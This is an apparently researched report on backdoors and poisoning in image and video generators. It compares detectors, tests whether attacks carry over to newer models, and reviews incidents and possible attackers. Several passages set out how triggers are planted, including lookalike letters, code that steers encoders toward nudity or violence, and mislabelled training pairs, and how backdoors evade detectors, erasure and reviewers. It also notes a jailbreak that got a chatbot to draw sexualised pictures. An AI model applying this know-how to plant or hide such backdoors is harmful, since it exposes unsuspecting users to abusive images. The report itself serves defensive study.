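$$\sum_{j=t}^{t+s}\left[\lVert M_L^{j+1}-M_L^{j}\rVert_F - \operatorname{mean}_{i<L}\lVert M_i^{j+1}-M_i^{j}\rVert_F\right]$$

$M_i^j$ is the map for word $i$ at step $j$, and $L$ is now the end marker. The first term is the change in the marker's map over one step, and the second is the average change in the other maps. A low total is suspicious. A more elaborate version, DAA-S, treats the maps as a network in which each map influences the others.

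The team compared DAA-S with the simpler T2IShield detector on five attacks. In one of them, unusual word order activates the backdoor, as in "The child at table drew on big paper."

| Attack | T2IShield, F1 | T2IShield, AUC | DAA-S, F1 | DAA-S, AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rickrolling | 97% | 100% | 99% | 100% |
| VillanDiffusion | 80% | 89% | 97% | 99% |
| EvilEdit | 8% | 57% | 75% | 80% |
| Word order | 1% | 94% | 67% | 98% |
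| BadT2I | 22% | 60% | 60% | 61% |

DAA-S is clearly better overall, but against BadT2I it is only slightly better than guessing. Some attackers also design their backdoors to leave little trace in attention maps.

T2IShield's results on the word-order attack are less bad than its F1 suggests. Its AUC of 94% means that its scores separate most triggered prompts from clean ones. The F1 is close to zero because the threshold suited the older attacks but doesn't suit this one. A defender who set the threshold using only clean prompts, for example by accepting a 5% false alarm rate, would probably catch many of these triggers without knowing about the attack.

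DAA's main advantage is speed. It needs only the first five or six of 50 generation steps, so it can stop a suspicious prompt after about 0.4 seconds. T2IShield takes about three seconds because it needs the finished picture.

### Comparing the picture with the prompt

Attention-based detectors need access to the model's internals, which customers of an online service don't have. *BlackMirror* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses only the prompt and the resulting pictures.

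BlackMirror has a language model list the objects in the prompt. A vision-language model then lists the objects in the picture several times, and BlackMirror keeps those that appear in at least half of the lists. Any object listed for only the prompt or only the picture is suspicious. If somebody asks for a dog with an umbrella and gets a cat with an umbrella, the cat is unexpected and the dog is missing.

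Generators make such mistakes without any backdoor, so BlackMirror has a second stage. It removes some of the objects that matched, such as the umbrella, from the prompt and generates five more pictures from the changed prompts. An ordinary mistake usually disappears when the prompt changes, while a backdoor keeps producing the cat as long as the trigger remains. The second stage reduced the share of clean prompts that BlackMirror wrongly flagged from 93% to 15%.

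Across eight tests of backdoors that swapped objects, added patches, changed styles or produced one fixed picture, average recall was 95% and F1 was 89%. UFID, an earlier detector that also needs no access to the model, had an F1 of 72% and wrongly flagged almost half of the clean prompts. UFID generates pictures from many variations of a prompt and flags the prompt if the pictures are too similar. This works well only when the backdoor always produces the same picture.

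The individual results are rough. Many of the false alarm rates are multiples of 4%, which suggests about 25 clean prompts per test. The paper's text also gives a false alarm rate below 5% for swapped objects, but the table shows 14% for BadT2I and 10% for EvilEdit.

A 15% false alarm rate is too high for checking every prompt on a large service, where triggers would be rare. BlackMirror seems better suited to auditing a model before release, when a person can look at the flagged pictures.

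Changing the prompt can also stop a backdoor without detecting it. In *Defending Text-to-image Diffusion Models*, Chew, Lu and colleagues (2024) replaced some words with synonyms or translations, introduced small spelling mistakes, and replaced lookalike letters with ordinary ones. The success rate fell from 100% to 0% for Rickrolling and for a backdoor planted through a personalisation technique, and from about 100% to about 30% for VillanDiffusion. FID on clean prompts improved slightly, so the changes apparently did little harm to image quality.

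This works because most of the triggers in these tests were exact strings, so a misspelling such as "beautful car" no longer matches the trigger "beautiful car". It will probably work much less well against the backdoor that Chen and colleagues tied to the meaning of a scene, because new wordings also trigger it.

A service could combine the two approaches by rewording a flagged prompt and generating the picture anyway. A false alarm would then affect the user very little.

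### Learning what normal denoising looks like

T2IShield and DAA each look for one known sign of a backdoor, which a new attack may not produce. In September 2026, Li, Liu and colleagues published a method called NDDL in *Learning Normal Diffusion Dynamics for Backdoor Defense in Text-to-Image Models*. NDDL instead learns how denoising normally proceeds and flags anything that departs from it.

At each step, NDDL summarises the attention maps, the latent and the predicted noise as a list of numbers, $r_t$. These include how concentrated the attention is and how much fine detail the latent contains. A small network, trained only on clean prompts, predicts the next summary, $\hat{r}_{t+1}$. The error is

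$$E_t = \frac{1}{d}\lVert r_{t+1}-\hat{r}_{t+1}\rVert_2^2$$

where $d$ is the length of the list. NDDL averages the error over short windows of about five steps and takes the highest average, because a brief disturbance would hardly show up in an average over the whole process. It sets the alarm threshold from the errors on other clean prompts, so the defender doesn't need any examples of attacks.

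The team tested five detectors on Stable Diffusion 1.5 with 1,000 clean and 1,000 triggered prompts per attack. The table gives the share of prompts each detector classified correctly.

| Attack | UFID | T2IShield | NaviT2I | STEDF | NDDL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadT2I | 71.5% | 84.8% | 96.3% | 99.3% | 99.0% |
| EvilEdit | 62.5% | 85.3% | 94.8% | 98.0% | 98.5% |
| MasqLoRA | 68.1% | 81.3% | 91.3% | 97.5% | 98.2% |
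| Rickrolling | 62.0% | 85.5% | 88.0% | 96.2% | 98.2% |
| STEBA | 52.7% | 73.3% | 79.8% | 89.3% | 96.8% |

NaviT2I measures how individual words change the activity of the model's neurons, and STEDF looks for patterns in the weights and over time. NDDL substantially outperforms STEDF only on STEBA, a recent attack designed to plant a backdoor more efficiently. On the other attacks, NDDL and STEDF score within two points of each other.

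Against BadT2I, NDDL was right 99% of the time when it used attention, the latent and the predicted noise together, but only 64% with attention alone, 60% with the latent alone and 59% with the predicted noise alone. It worked best on steps 16 to 30, so it probably can't stop generation as early as DAA can.

NDDL locates the trigger by replacing each word in turn with words that carry little meaning, such as "the" or "some", and checking whether the error falls. It identified every part of the trigger in 99% of prompts with a one-word trigger and 89% of those with a whole-sentence trigger. A service could then delete those words and keep the rest of the prompt.

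The comparison with older detectors is less certain, because their scores vary widely between papers. T2IShield's AUC against EvilEdit was 86% in the NDDL tests but 57% and 64% for its two versions in the DAA tests. UFID's AUC against Rickrolling was 62% in the NDDL tests and 98% in the DAA tests. Different triggers, targets and settings may explain these gaps, but they are too large to rank detectors using results from separate papers. To rank them, an independent team would have to run them all on the same poisoned models.

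Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Exposes the Trigger*, also learn from clean prompts, but they disturb the model first. Their detector, SET, multiplies the attention scores by a factor $\lambda$ before the model turns them into weights:

$$R^{\lambda} = \operatorname{softmax}(\lambda S)\,V$$

$S$ holds the scores, $V$ holds the values, and softmax converts the scores into weights that add up to 1. A $\lambda$ above 1 concentrates attention on the words that already had the most. Changes in $R$ are usually small and smooth for clean prompts, but larger and less regular for triggered ones. In the team's tests, SET's AUC averaged 9.1% higher than the best earlier detector's, with the largest gains on triggers hidden in natural sentences.

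### Searching for the trigger

Trigger inversion searches for an input that would produce the backdoor's effect, with the aim of finding the trigger before anyone uses it. *Elijah* (An, Chou and colleagues, 2023) introduced a version for diffusion models whose trigger is a pattern added to the starting noise, such as a white square in one corner.

Ordinary starting noise averages zero, and so does the model's prediction of it. To make the backdoor work, the attacker has to train the model to carry the added pattern from one step to the next. Elijah therefore looks for a pattern $\tau$ that the model carries forward in this way, by minimising

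$$\left\lVert \mathbb{E}_{\epsilon}\left[M(\epsilon+\tau,\,T)\right]-\lambda\tau\right\rVert$$

$M$ is the model's noise prediction at the first and noisiest step, $T$. The average is over many samples of random noise $\epsilon$, and $\lambda$ is a constant that sets how much of the pattern should remain. Elijah then adds the pattern it found to fresh noise, generates a batch of pictures and measures how much they differ. If they are nearly identical, the model probably has a backdoor. Elijah's detection accuracy was close to 100% on 151 clean and 296 backdoored models. According to *BlackMirror*, TERD, a 2024 framework by Mo and colleagues, is another defence for diffusion models that work without prompts.

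Noise suits this kind of search because it consists of continuous numbers, so the search can improve a candidate pattern gradually by following the gradient. The researchers also knew what mathematical form to look for, because the early attacks worked by shifting the noise.

Text triggers are hard to find by searching because words are discrete and the number of possible combinations is huge. A user can't type an input halfway between "cool" and "warm", and a vocabulary of 50,000 word pieces allows 2.5 billion possible two-piece triggers and 125 trillion three-piece ones. Detectors that inspect only the starting noise also miss text triggers, which leave the noise unchanged, as Wang and colleagues point out in *T2IShield*.

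A defender could search the continuous space of embeddings, as some concept erasure methods do. But a clean model that can draw nudity also has embeddings that produce it, so finding one doesn't prove there is a backdoor. The defender would need to show that an unexpected word leads to such an embedding. Elijah's test for identical pictures would often fail as well, because many text backdoors change only one object and leave the rest of the picture varied.

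Noise triggers are a smaller risk for people who type innocent prompts. The software normally generates the starting noise, so an attacker would also have to tamper with the software or persuade people to use a particular noise pattern.

### Sudden shifts in meaning

Comparing a suspicious adapter with its base model is a more practical way to look for text triggers. Lyu and colleagues, who created the MasqLoRA attack, suggest checking common phrases related to whatever the adapter is supposed to draw. For an adapter that draws cars, one could calculate

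$$\cos_{\text{base}}(\text{car},\,\text{cool car}) - \cos_{\text{adapter}}(\text{car},\,\text{cool car})$$

which is how much less similar the two phrases become when the adapter is loaded. A harmless adapter should change this only slightly. MasqLoRA makes "cool car" mean "cat", so the similarity drops sharply, and the researchers saw this drop in both the text encoder and the denoiser.

The comparison in the text encoder requires no pictures, so a sharing site could test thousands of phrases on every upload with little computation, though this would still miss a secret key. The evidence is also very limited, because the team illustrates the drop with an example but gives no rate of missed backdoors or false alarms for a collection of adapters. Some harmless style adapters deliberately change what a phrase means, which could cause false alarms.

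Comparing weights is less promising for detecting well-hidden backdoors. Braun and colleagues used WeightWatcher, a tool that looks for unusual statistics in a model's weights, to compare their poisoned models with a clean one. The cross-attention backdoor stood out, but the text-encoder backdoor and the deepest one, which survived concept erasure best, were harder to spot.

T2IShield did better on the deepest backdoor, separating triggered prompts from clean ones with an AUC of about 90% in the celebrity task. A backdoor that survives erasure can therefore still disturb the attention maps enough for an older detector to flag it, at least when the prompt contains the trigger. The team doesn't report the same test for nudity.

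### Accuracy, access and cost

| Detector | Signal | Access needed | Accuracy in its developers' tests | Attacks tested | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T2IShield | Similar attention maps | Inside of the model | F1 of 87–89% | 2 | About 0.01 seconds on top of one picture |
| DAA-S | Slow change in attention | Inside of the model | F1 of 79%, AUC of 88% | 5 | 0.4 seconds per prompt |
| BlackMirror | Mismatch between prompt and picture | Prompts and pictures only | F1 of 89%, 15% false alarms | 5, in 8 variants | Five extra pictures per prompt |
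| NDDL | Departure from normal denoising | Inside of the model, some clean prompts | 97–99% correct | 5 | Training a small network, then part or all of one generation per prompt |
| Elijah | A noise pattern that the model carries forward | Inside of the model | Close to 100% | 3, all with noise triggers | One search per model |
| Semantic probing | Sudden drop in similarity between phrases | Adapter and base model | No error rates | 1 | Text comparisons, plus denoiser runs for a fuller check |

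NDDL looks like the best choice for a service that runs its own model, if other teams can reproduce its results. A customer without access to the weights has to rely on a method like BlackMirror. Semantic probing best suits a sharing site, which has to judge files before anybody uses them, but the evidence for it is the weakest.

### When there is no trigger

Nearly all of these methods assume that prompts fall into two groups, those with a trigger and those without. The attack by Wu and colleagues that made "a photo of a cat" produce hateful memes does not divide prompts this way. Apparently nobody has tested these detectors on it, but their designs give some idea of how they would perform.

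T2IShield and DAA would probably have difficulty detecting this attack. They detect triggers that override the rest of the prompt, but here the word "cat" has acquired a different meaning, and the model may process it like any other word. NDDL could fail if the supposedly clean prompts used to train it include some about cats, because it will learn that the poisoned response is normal. Rewording the prompt wouldn't help much either, because the attack doesn't depend on the exact wording.

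BlackMirror has a better chance of detecting a backdoor that replaces a cat with a cartoon figure, because the missing cat and the added figure would both persist in further pictures. But it compares lists of objects, so it could easily miss a model that draws a nude woman when somebody asks for "a woman", since the prompt and the picture both contain a woman. It could just as easily miss sexualisation that a model has learned from contaminated data without any attack. An output safety checker is more useful in these cases.

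A defender checking an adapter or fine-tuned checkpoint often has the original model too, and could give both models the same everyday prompts and starting noise, then look for prompts where only the new model's pictures are unsafe or don't show what the prompt asked for. At the three seconds per picture measured in the DAA tests, running 5,000 prompts through both models would take about nine hours on one graphics card. That is practical for a company about to deploy a model, and probably for a sharing site's most popular uploads. The comparison would miss any poisoned word that wasn't in the 5,000 prompts, and any problem the original model already had.

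## Do the results hold for transformer, flow-matching and video generators?

Researchers tested most of these attacks and detectors on Stable Diffusion 1.x or 2.x, and developers have since replaced much of that design. Mislabelled image-caption pairs should corrupt newer models in the same way. But attacks and detectors aimed at a particular component often need rebuilding. Very few teams have measured how often a poisoned newer model produces explicit or violent output.

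### What replaced the old parts

The older denoisers are U-Nets, built largely from layers that combine neighbouring parts of the picture. Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX use transformers, which divide the latent into small patches and process each patch using information from all the others.

Text encoders have also grown in number and size. Chen, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Tuning Just Enough*, count one in Stable Diffusion 1.5, two in Stable Diffusion XL and FLUX, three in Stable Diffusion 3 and four in HiDream-I1. The three in Stable Diffusion 3 have about 5.6 billion weights in total, most of them in a language model called T5-XXL, compared with about 0.12 billion in version 1.5's single encoder.

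Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX also combine words with the image differently. Cross-attention gives every layer the same word embeddings, whereas these models use joint attention, which puts words and image patches into one sequence where each supplies queries, keys and values. A word's representation therefore changes as it passes through the layers, depending on the other words and on the half-finished picture.

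This matters for EvilEdit, which calculates new key and value matrices from the trigger's fixed embedding. Later layers no longer receive that embedding, so there the calculation is at best an approximation. T2IShield and DAA read each word's map from cross-attention. A developer could extract similar maps from joint attention, but would have to check whether triggers distort them in the same way. CSTI compares a run that uses the prompt with one that doesn't. FLUX.1 [dev] normally needs only one run per step, so the detector would have to add the second. FlowGuard depends least on these parts, and its developers have already tried it on Stable Diffusion 3.5.

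Old poisoned adapters and ControlNets don't fit the new models, whose matrices have different shapes. That protects users only until somebody trains new ones.

### Flow matching and the mislabelled pair

Many newer generators use flow matching, which trains the denoiser to predict a direction of travel instead of the noise. Training mixes a clean latent $z_0$ with random noise $\epsilon$ along a straight line:

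$$z_t = (1-t)\,z_0 + t\,\epsilon$$

Here $t$ runs from 0 for the clean latent to 1 for pure noise. The direction along this line, called the velocity, is $\epsilon - z_0$, and the loss is

$$L = \mathbb{E}\left[\lVert v_\theta(z_t, t, y) - (\epsilon - z_0) \rVert_2^2\right]$$

where $v_\theta$ is the model's prediction and $y$ is the caption. To generate a picture, the program starts from noise and follows the predicted velocity backwards in small steps.

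As in the noise-prediction loss, the caption is only an input, so a car captioned "a cat" pulls the model towards cars when it reads "cat". The two losses are in fact closely related. Any velocity prediction $\hat v$ implies a noise prediction, $\hat\epsilon = z_t + (1-t)\hat v$, and substituting this gives

$$\lVert \hat v - (\epsilon - z_0) \rVert^2 = \frac{\lVert \hat\epsilon - \epsilon \rVert^2}{(1-t)^2}$$

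So a mislabelled pair contributes the same error as before, with a different weight at each noise level.

The effect is clearest at the start of generation, $t = 1$. The latent there contains no trace of the image, so the best possible prediction is $\epsilon$ minus the average training latent for that caption. If $a$ of the $a+n$ images captioned "a photo of a cat" are memes, they make up $a/(a+n)$ of that average, the same fraction as in the earlier formula for the cat attack.

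*BadAction* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses this loss to plant a backdoor in a video generator. It adds a second copy of the loss for the poisoned examples, with the velocity of the attacker's video as the target. Friedrich's contamination experiments also used a flow-matching model, so their results don't have to be extrapolated from an older design.

### Attacking one encoder out of three

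Rickrolling altered the only text encoder in Stable Diffusion 1.x. Stable Diffusion 3 has three text encoders (CLIP-L, CLIP-G and T5-XXL), and any encoder left unaltered still passes on the user's real request. Chen, Jeong and colleagues therefore applied the same kind of training to different combinations of the three.

| What the trigger changes | Encoders altered | Success |
|---|---|---|
| The whole picture | Both CLIP encoders | 70% |
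| The whole picture | All three | 98% |
| One object | CLIP-G | 100% |
| The style | Both CLIP encoders | 100% |
| An action | Both CLIP encoders | 76% |

Extra encoders offer some protection against an attacker who can alter only one of them and wants to replace the entire picture, but little against smaller changes. They also don't force the attacker to train many weights, since low-rank adapters with at most 0.2% as many weights as the encoders worked about as well as full training.

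The experiment used harmless targets, such as a cat or an old games console, so it didn't test explicit or disturbing ones. Turning a landscape into pornography would resemble the first kind of change, while adding blood to a scene might be closer to a change of object or style.

### Erasing nudity from a poisoned FLUX model

Braun and colleagues used FLUX.1 [dev] to repeat their test of whether backdoors survive concept erasure. They poisoned the model, erased nudity with ESD or UCE, and counted exposed body parts in the pictures it generated from the same 931 mostly sexual prompts.

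| Erasure method | No attack | Text-encoder backdoor | Attention backdoor | Deepest backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 275 | 287 | 377 | 761 |
| UCE | 245 | 252 | 354 | 702 |

The deepest backdoor nearly tripled the count, while the text-encoder version barely mattered, much as in the celebrity tests with UCE.

The increase on FLUX is smaller than on Stable Diffusion 1.4, where the deepest backdoor raised UCE's detection count from 83 to 897. This is partly because erasure worked less well on FLUX, where erased models still produced at least 245 detections without poisoning.

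Braun and colleagues call the test preliminary. They tried only the two methods easiest to adapt, neither of which searches for hidden routes to the concept, and they didn't test data poisoning on FLUX. The result is good evidence that a deep backdoor can survive erasure in a transformer, but it provides very little evidence about innocent prompts.

### Backdoors in the program code

The most direct evidence about innocent prompts on newer models comes from an attack that doesn't change the trained weights. In *Architectural Backdoors in Vision-Language Model Supply Chains via Representation Steering*, Briglia, Maljkovic and colleagues (July 2026) hid the backdoor in the code that runs a generator's text encoders. When a prompt contains the trigger, the code pushes the encoder's internal representation towards nudity or violence. Without the trigger, the model works exactly as before.

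The team replaced one letter in each of 10,481 everyday captions with a Cyrillic lookalike. A vision-language model then checked each picture for nudity or violence.

| Generator | Nudity, no trigger | Nudity, with trigger | Violence, no trigger | Violence, with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 0.3% | 19.3% | 0.1% | 27.0% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 0.6% | 46.9% | 0.0% | 52.4% |
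| FLUX.1 | 0.8% | 90.5% | 0.0% | 91.4% |

A second set of 1,600 harmless prompts gave similar results, except that violence reached 76.8% on Stable Diffusion 3.5. These tests of explicit and violent targets are much larger than the earlier ones, and the prompts were innocent apart from the altered letter. As with Rickrolling, ordinary users would encounter the trigger only in a prompt that someone else had altered.

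Briglia and colleagues suggest that more expressive text encoders amplify the effect, which would make newer models more vulnerable. This is possible, but the attacker chooses the strength of the push, and a given strength may not be equivalent across encoders. The table is stronger evidence that the attack works on FLUX than that FLUX is more vulnerable than Stable Diffusion 2.1. The judge was a single model answering yes or no, and human labels would make the exact rates more reliable.

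A tool that scans for unusual trained weights would miss this backdoor, because it leaves those weights unchanged. Ordinary fine-tuning wouldn't necessarily remove it either. Formats like safetensors keep code out of the weight file, but a repository can include its own code alongside that file, and many legitimate models need users to let such code run. Loading the weights with the official library's code would avoid the problem, provided that code is clean.

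Reading the code is an unreliable defence. Briglia's team gave 14 machine-learning practitioners clean and backdoored versions of the files for two vision-language models. Nobody raised a security concern in the first 15 minutes, and for each model, most preferred the backdoored version. After a warning and five more minutes, one person found one of the two backdoors. The test was small and short. Automatically comparing a file with the official version would at least show which lines had changed.

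The team also built a detector that tracks how a model's internal representation changes from layer to layer. It caught 92% of triggered inputs in an image-search model, with a 10% false alarm rate, and all of them in a question-answering model, with a 3% false alarm rate. They didn't test it on image generators.

### Generators that draw token by token

Some newer systems don't remove noise at all. An autoregressive generator turns a picture into a sequence of tokens, much like words, and predicts them one at a time. For a picture with tokens $x_1, \dots, x_m$ and a caption $y$, the training loss is

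$$-\sum_{i=1}^{m} \log p_\theta(x_i \mid x_{<i},\, y)$$

where $x_{<i}$ means the tokens before $x_i$. The caption is once more just an input, so a mislabelled pair teaches the wrong association here as well.

In *Token by Token, Compromised*, Braun, Grebe and colleagues (2026) tested poisoning on models that generate both text and pictures. They fine-tuned the models on 10,000 image-caption pairs, 100 of them poisoned, to make ordinary words such as "proud" and "smart" add a flag, symbol or logo to the picture. The target appeared in 34–62% of pictures from Liquid and 40–86% from Janus-Pro, but only 4–17% from Emu3 and Anole. Anole's low rate may be because it draws the targets badly. When asked for a rainbow flag, it produced one only 18% of the time.

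The trigger doesn't have to be related to the target. In an attack on Liquid's weights, the trigger word "pillow" produced smoking scenes with matching text about as often as "tobacco" did. In most tests the target rarely appeared without the trigger, but one poisoned Anole model showed smoking in 9.8% of pictures without the trigger, compared with 18.7% with it.

The paper shows nudity and gore only in censored samples and reports no success rates for them. The samples show that Liquid and Emu3 can be made to produce unsafe images, but not how reliably. Detectors built for diffusion models can't be applied directly because these generators have no denoising process to monitor. Four prompt scanners also performed poorly, and the best flagged only 4–6% of prompts with a common trigger word.

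### What time hides in a video

A video can convey a message that no single frame contains. In *BadVideo*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two text-to-video models so that a trigger in the prompt produced one of three changes: a swear word appeared in two halves in different frames, a political billboard in the background turned into an insult, or the scene gradually became unsettling. The videos were still meant to show what the user had asked for. None of the targets was sexual or showed explicit violence.

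Human viewers found the attacker's intended change in 90–92% of videos from LaVie and 80–94% of those from Open-Sora 1.2, a transformer that uses a form of flow matching. After LaVie was fine-tuned on clean videos, the attack still succeeded more than 80% of the time, as measured by a vision-language model.

Two dedicated moderation models, from OpenAI and Meta, caught none of the videos. GPT-4o caught 12%, rising to 52% when the researchers told it to look for content that unfolds over time. That higher rate required all 16 frames and fell to 2% with a single frame.

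These failures don't mean that pornography would get past a filter as easily. A single frame can reveal nudity, so an image classifier that checks enough frames has a fair chance of catching it. Checking only one frame per second, as Wang and colleagues say Sora did, could miss something brief. Insults and menace are harder to catch this way because they depend on how the frames fit together.

*BadAction*, from September 2026, backdoors interactive video generators, where the user steers a camera through a generated world. A short sequence of camera movements triggers the backdoor and freezes the picture. Viewers judged 90% of the triggered videos frozen. The attack isn't designed to produce explicit or violent content, so the experiment mainly shows that a trigger can be something other than text or an image. A user might make those movements by chance, but Wu and colleagues don't measure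 how often.

Their tests give some information about how older detectors perform on a newer design, the transformer Wan2.1. T2IShield caught at least 86% of inputs with image or text triggers, but only half of those with the movement trigger. UFID caught 18% of inputs with the movement trigger. Wan2.1 still uses cross-attention for its text, so these results don't establish how well T2IShield would work with joint attention. Some of the published percentages are impossible with the stated 100 samples, so the figures are best treated as rough.

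### Current open models and closed services

Nobody seems to have published a poisoning or backdoor attack on Qwen-Image, FLUX.2 or Z-Image, three recent families of open models. The work on autoregressive generators used FLUX.2 only to make the poisoned training pictures. Independent researchers can download these models, so they could run the missing tests, starting with mislabelled pairs and a few thousand everyday prompts.

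Outsiders can count how often a closed service returns unsafe pictures for innocent prompts, but they can't inspect the training data, compare the weights with an earlier copy, or plant a test backdoor to see whether the company's safeguards remove it. Only the company, or an auditor it gives access to, can run those checks.

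## Who would do this, and what incidents show

There seems to be no publicly confirmed case of anyone poisoning an image generator to shock its users. The known attacks of this kind are researchers' experiments. The closest real incidents involved stolen passwords, a language model that gave one false answer, and artists who want generators to draw badly.

### The nearest cases

In June 2024, an extension for ComfyUI, a popular graphical interface for Stable Diffusion, turned out to be stealing its users' logins. It was supposed to connect the interface to language models such as GPT-4. vpnMentor's *ComfyUI Users Targeted by Malicious Custom Node* (2024) confirmed from the code that the extension collected browser passwords and other data. A group called NullBulge took credit and said that AI art harms the creative industry, according to 404 Media's *Hackers Target AI Users With Malicious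 Stable Diffusion Tool on GitHub*.

NullBulge was apparently one man, Ryan Kramer from California. The U.S. Attorney's Office's *Santa Clarita Man Agrees to Plead Guilty to Hacking Disney Employee's Computer* says Kramer posted a program presented as an AI art tool, then used it to get into a Disney employee's computer. He downloaded about 1.1 terabytes of internal company messages and files, posed as a member of a fake Russian hacktivist group, and threatened to publish them. When the employee didn't respond, Kramer released the files along with the employee's bank and medical information. At least two other people had installed the program, which 404 Media's *Man Who Hacked Disney With Malicious AI Tool Pleads Guilty* identifies as the ComfyUI extension. MyNewsLA reported that Kramer was sentenced to one year and three months in prison, news that Hoodline's *Santa Clarita Man Sentenced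 For Disney Slack Hack* (2026) dates to May 2026.

The protest explanation is doubtful, because Yona, in *Man Pleads Guilty To Disney Slack Hack Attack*, calls Kramer's motives unclear, and threatening to publish an employee's medical records does nothing for artists. None of these accounts mentions any change to the pictures people generated. But the case shows that people who make AI images will install code from strangers. Somebody with that access could also have replaced their prompts or added a backdoor like the one Briglia's team hid in program code. Kramer targeted passwords, which were probably more useful to him.

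A smaller case from May 2026 also involved code. *Malicious ML Model Report* (Ali, 2026) describes files on Hugging Face, named as LoRA weights, that ran commands and read sensitive files when a program loaded them. The site had flagged the files as unsafe but still let people download them.

PoisonGPT is closer to poisoning, but it was a language model and a publicity exercise. In *PoisonGPT* (2023), Huynh and Hardouin described how their company, Mithril Security, edited the open model GPT-J-6B so that it named Yuri Gagarin as the first person on the moon. They uploaded it under a name that differed by one letter from that of the model's real developer, EleutherAI. The edited model's accuracy on the ToxiGen benchmark differed from the original's by only 0.1%, which isn't surprising because ToxiGen tests how models handle toxic language, not whether they get facts about the moon right.

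Wu and colleagues cite PoisonGPT as a real-world incident, which overstates what happened. The upload page said that the model was for research and didn't come from EleutherAI, though it didn't mention the false fact. People downloaded the model just over 40 times, and Huynh told Vice that most of them probably knew about the edit (*Researchers Demonstrate AI 'Supply Chain' Disinfo Attack With 'PoisonGPT'*, 2023). Mithril was also developing a product to prove where a model came from, so it had a commercial reason to make the threat look serious.

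Artists who use Nightshade alter their pictures before posting them, in the hope that developers who scrape the pictures without permission will end up training worse image generators. They want to spoil the generators' output, not make it explicit. It is unclear whether these altered pictures have noticeably damaged any generator that a company has released.

Two reports describe popular chatbots producing disturbing pictures, and neither suggests that anyone had poisoned the models. In *ChatGPT and Gemini are 'restoring' blank images into creepy, unsettling nightmare-fuel*, Gangwar (2026) got such pictures by asking for repairs to a photo that was blank or missing. The site judged one of Gemini's pictures too bad to publish. The same month, the security company Mindgard got ChatGPT to draw sexualised and violent scenes by slightly changing a widely shared joke prompt, according to Capital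 FM's *ChatGPT can be made to generate sexualised and violent images, researchers find*. OpenAI said it had taken action.

### Possible attackers

With no known attackers to study, the costs and risks in this table are rough judgements.

| Attacker | Access needed | Cost | Gain | Chance of exposure | Easier way to the same end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People harassing a community | A model or adapter that its members use | Low to train, high to spread | Members see hateful pictures from a tool they trust | Moderate, because victims may complain | Posting the pictures where members will see them |
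| Rivals and extortionists | A model that the target company adopts, or work as its contractor | High | Damage to a competitor, or a ransom | High for extortionists, who have to contact the victim | Publicising the service's existing failures, or stealing data |
| Protesters | Pictures that developers scrape | Low per picture, but a large model may need many | Worse models and publicity | Low, unless they claim credit | Campaigning, or spoiling pictures without explicit content |
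| Pranksters | An adapter that strangers download | Low | Other people's reactions | Moderate | Sharing a prompt that makes a chatbot draw something disturbing |
| Insiders | Data, weights or code they already work with | Low in effort, high if caught | Revenge or payment | High, because few people have access | Leaking or deleting files |
| People who want hidden access to removed content | An adapter with a secret trigger on a site or service | Low | Forbidden pictures, or money from selling the trigger | Low while the trigger stays secret | Running an open model |

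For most of these people, training a poisoned model is easier than getting others to use it. Wu's team needed 5 to 20 images to corrupt one prompt, and Chen and colleagues assume an attacker with ordinary consumer hardware. In *LoRATK*, Liu, Zhong and colleagues point out that language models from unknown publishers rarely attract users, but people are more willing to try a stranger's adapter because doing so takes little effort. The same is probably true of image models.

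The most popular image adapters get hundreds of thousands or even millions of downloads, according to Lyu and colleagues. But a new upload has a lot of competition. Chen and colleagues cite 868,069 adapters trained in a month on Civitai alone. They also report that harmless-looking variants of popular adapters got more than 100 downloads within 24 hours. They say they kept their poisoned uploads private, so the downloaded variants were presumably clean. The pilot suggests that people will try a lookalike, but not that a poisoned one would stay online or spread.

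Harassment is the motive that best fits the cat experiment, because the attacker can choose a word that members of a community are likely to type, such as the name of a religious garment. Wu and colleagues note that other people may see nothing wrong with the meme until they learn what it means. A moderator might therefore not understand the complaint, which could make the attack last longer.

The number of victims could still be very small. As an invented example, if 10,000 people use a poisoned adapter, 2% of them belong to the targeted community, and a tenth of those type the chosen word, the attack reaches 20 people. Posting the same meme on a forum would probably reach more of them within hours. Somebody who wants to reach a particular group would do much better with a service made for that group than with a general-purpose adapter.

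Extortion looks like a poor use of poisoning. To prove the threat is real, the attacker has to show the company a prompt that produces the offensive picture. The company can then block that prompt. If it worries that other prompts are poisoned, it can switch to a clean model, such as an older version, if it has one. A company can't take back stolen files, which may be why data theft is a much more common basis for threats. A rival trying to sabotage a competitor doesn't have to reveal anything, but it has little control over which model the competitor will adopt.

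An insider, such as a contractor, may already control the fine-tuning and so doesn't need to distribute anything. The main deterrent is that the company knows who worked on the model and may have records of each change. Those records won't help much if nobody notices the poisoning until the contractor has left and several other people have modified the model.

Protesters have less reason to make a generator produce explicit pictures. An artist who wants companies to stop scraping can do that by making the scraped pictures useless. Pornography in response to ordinary prompts would mostly hurt people who had nothing to do with the scraping, and it could easily turn the public against the protest.

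### Why not just use an open model?

Anyone who wants explicit or violent pictures can already make them with an open model, so a sceptic could say that poisoning is pointless. *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* draws on more than 40 million user-generated images and over 230,000 models from CivitAI, and finds a disproportionate rise in not-safe-for-work content.

The argument works well against attackers who only want the pictures. It also casts doubt on a business described by Chen and colleagues, in which an attacker hides explicit abilities in a popular adapter and sells the secret trigger. Customers could find openly explicit adapters for free, and any customer could post the trigger online. The scheme makes more sense for content that sharing sites remove, or for customers who lack a suitable computer and depend on a website's generator. Even then, private file sharing or a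 less strict website would often be simpler. Chen and colleagues present the scheme as a plausible incentive and don't claim that anyone has tried it.

The argument fails when the attacker wants to harm somebody else, because then it matters who sees the picture and who gets the blame. A harasser who poisons a model with hateful memes already has the memes. Making another on a home computer harms nobody, but the poisoned model might harm a Jewish user who asks for an ordinary picture and gets a hateful meme instead. Similarly, a rival company gains nothing from a private collection of explicit pictures but might gain a lot if a competitor's service shows one to a customer.

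A better sceptical argument is that attackers have easier ways to cause the same harm. Harassers can send pictures directly, and rivals can look for prompts that already make a service produce harmful pictures. Mindgard's experiment suggests that searching for such prompts can work even against a major company's product. Both methods are quick and don't require persuading anyone to install a model.

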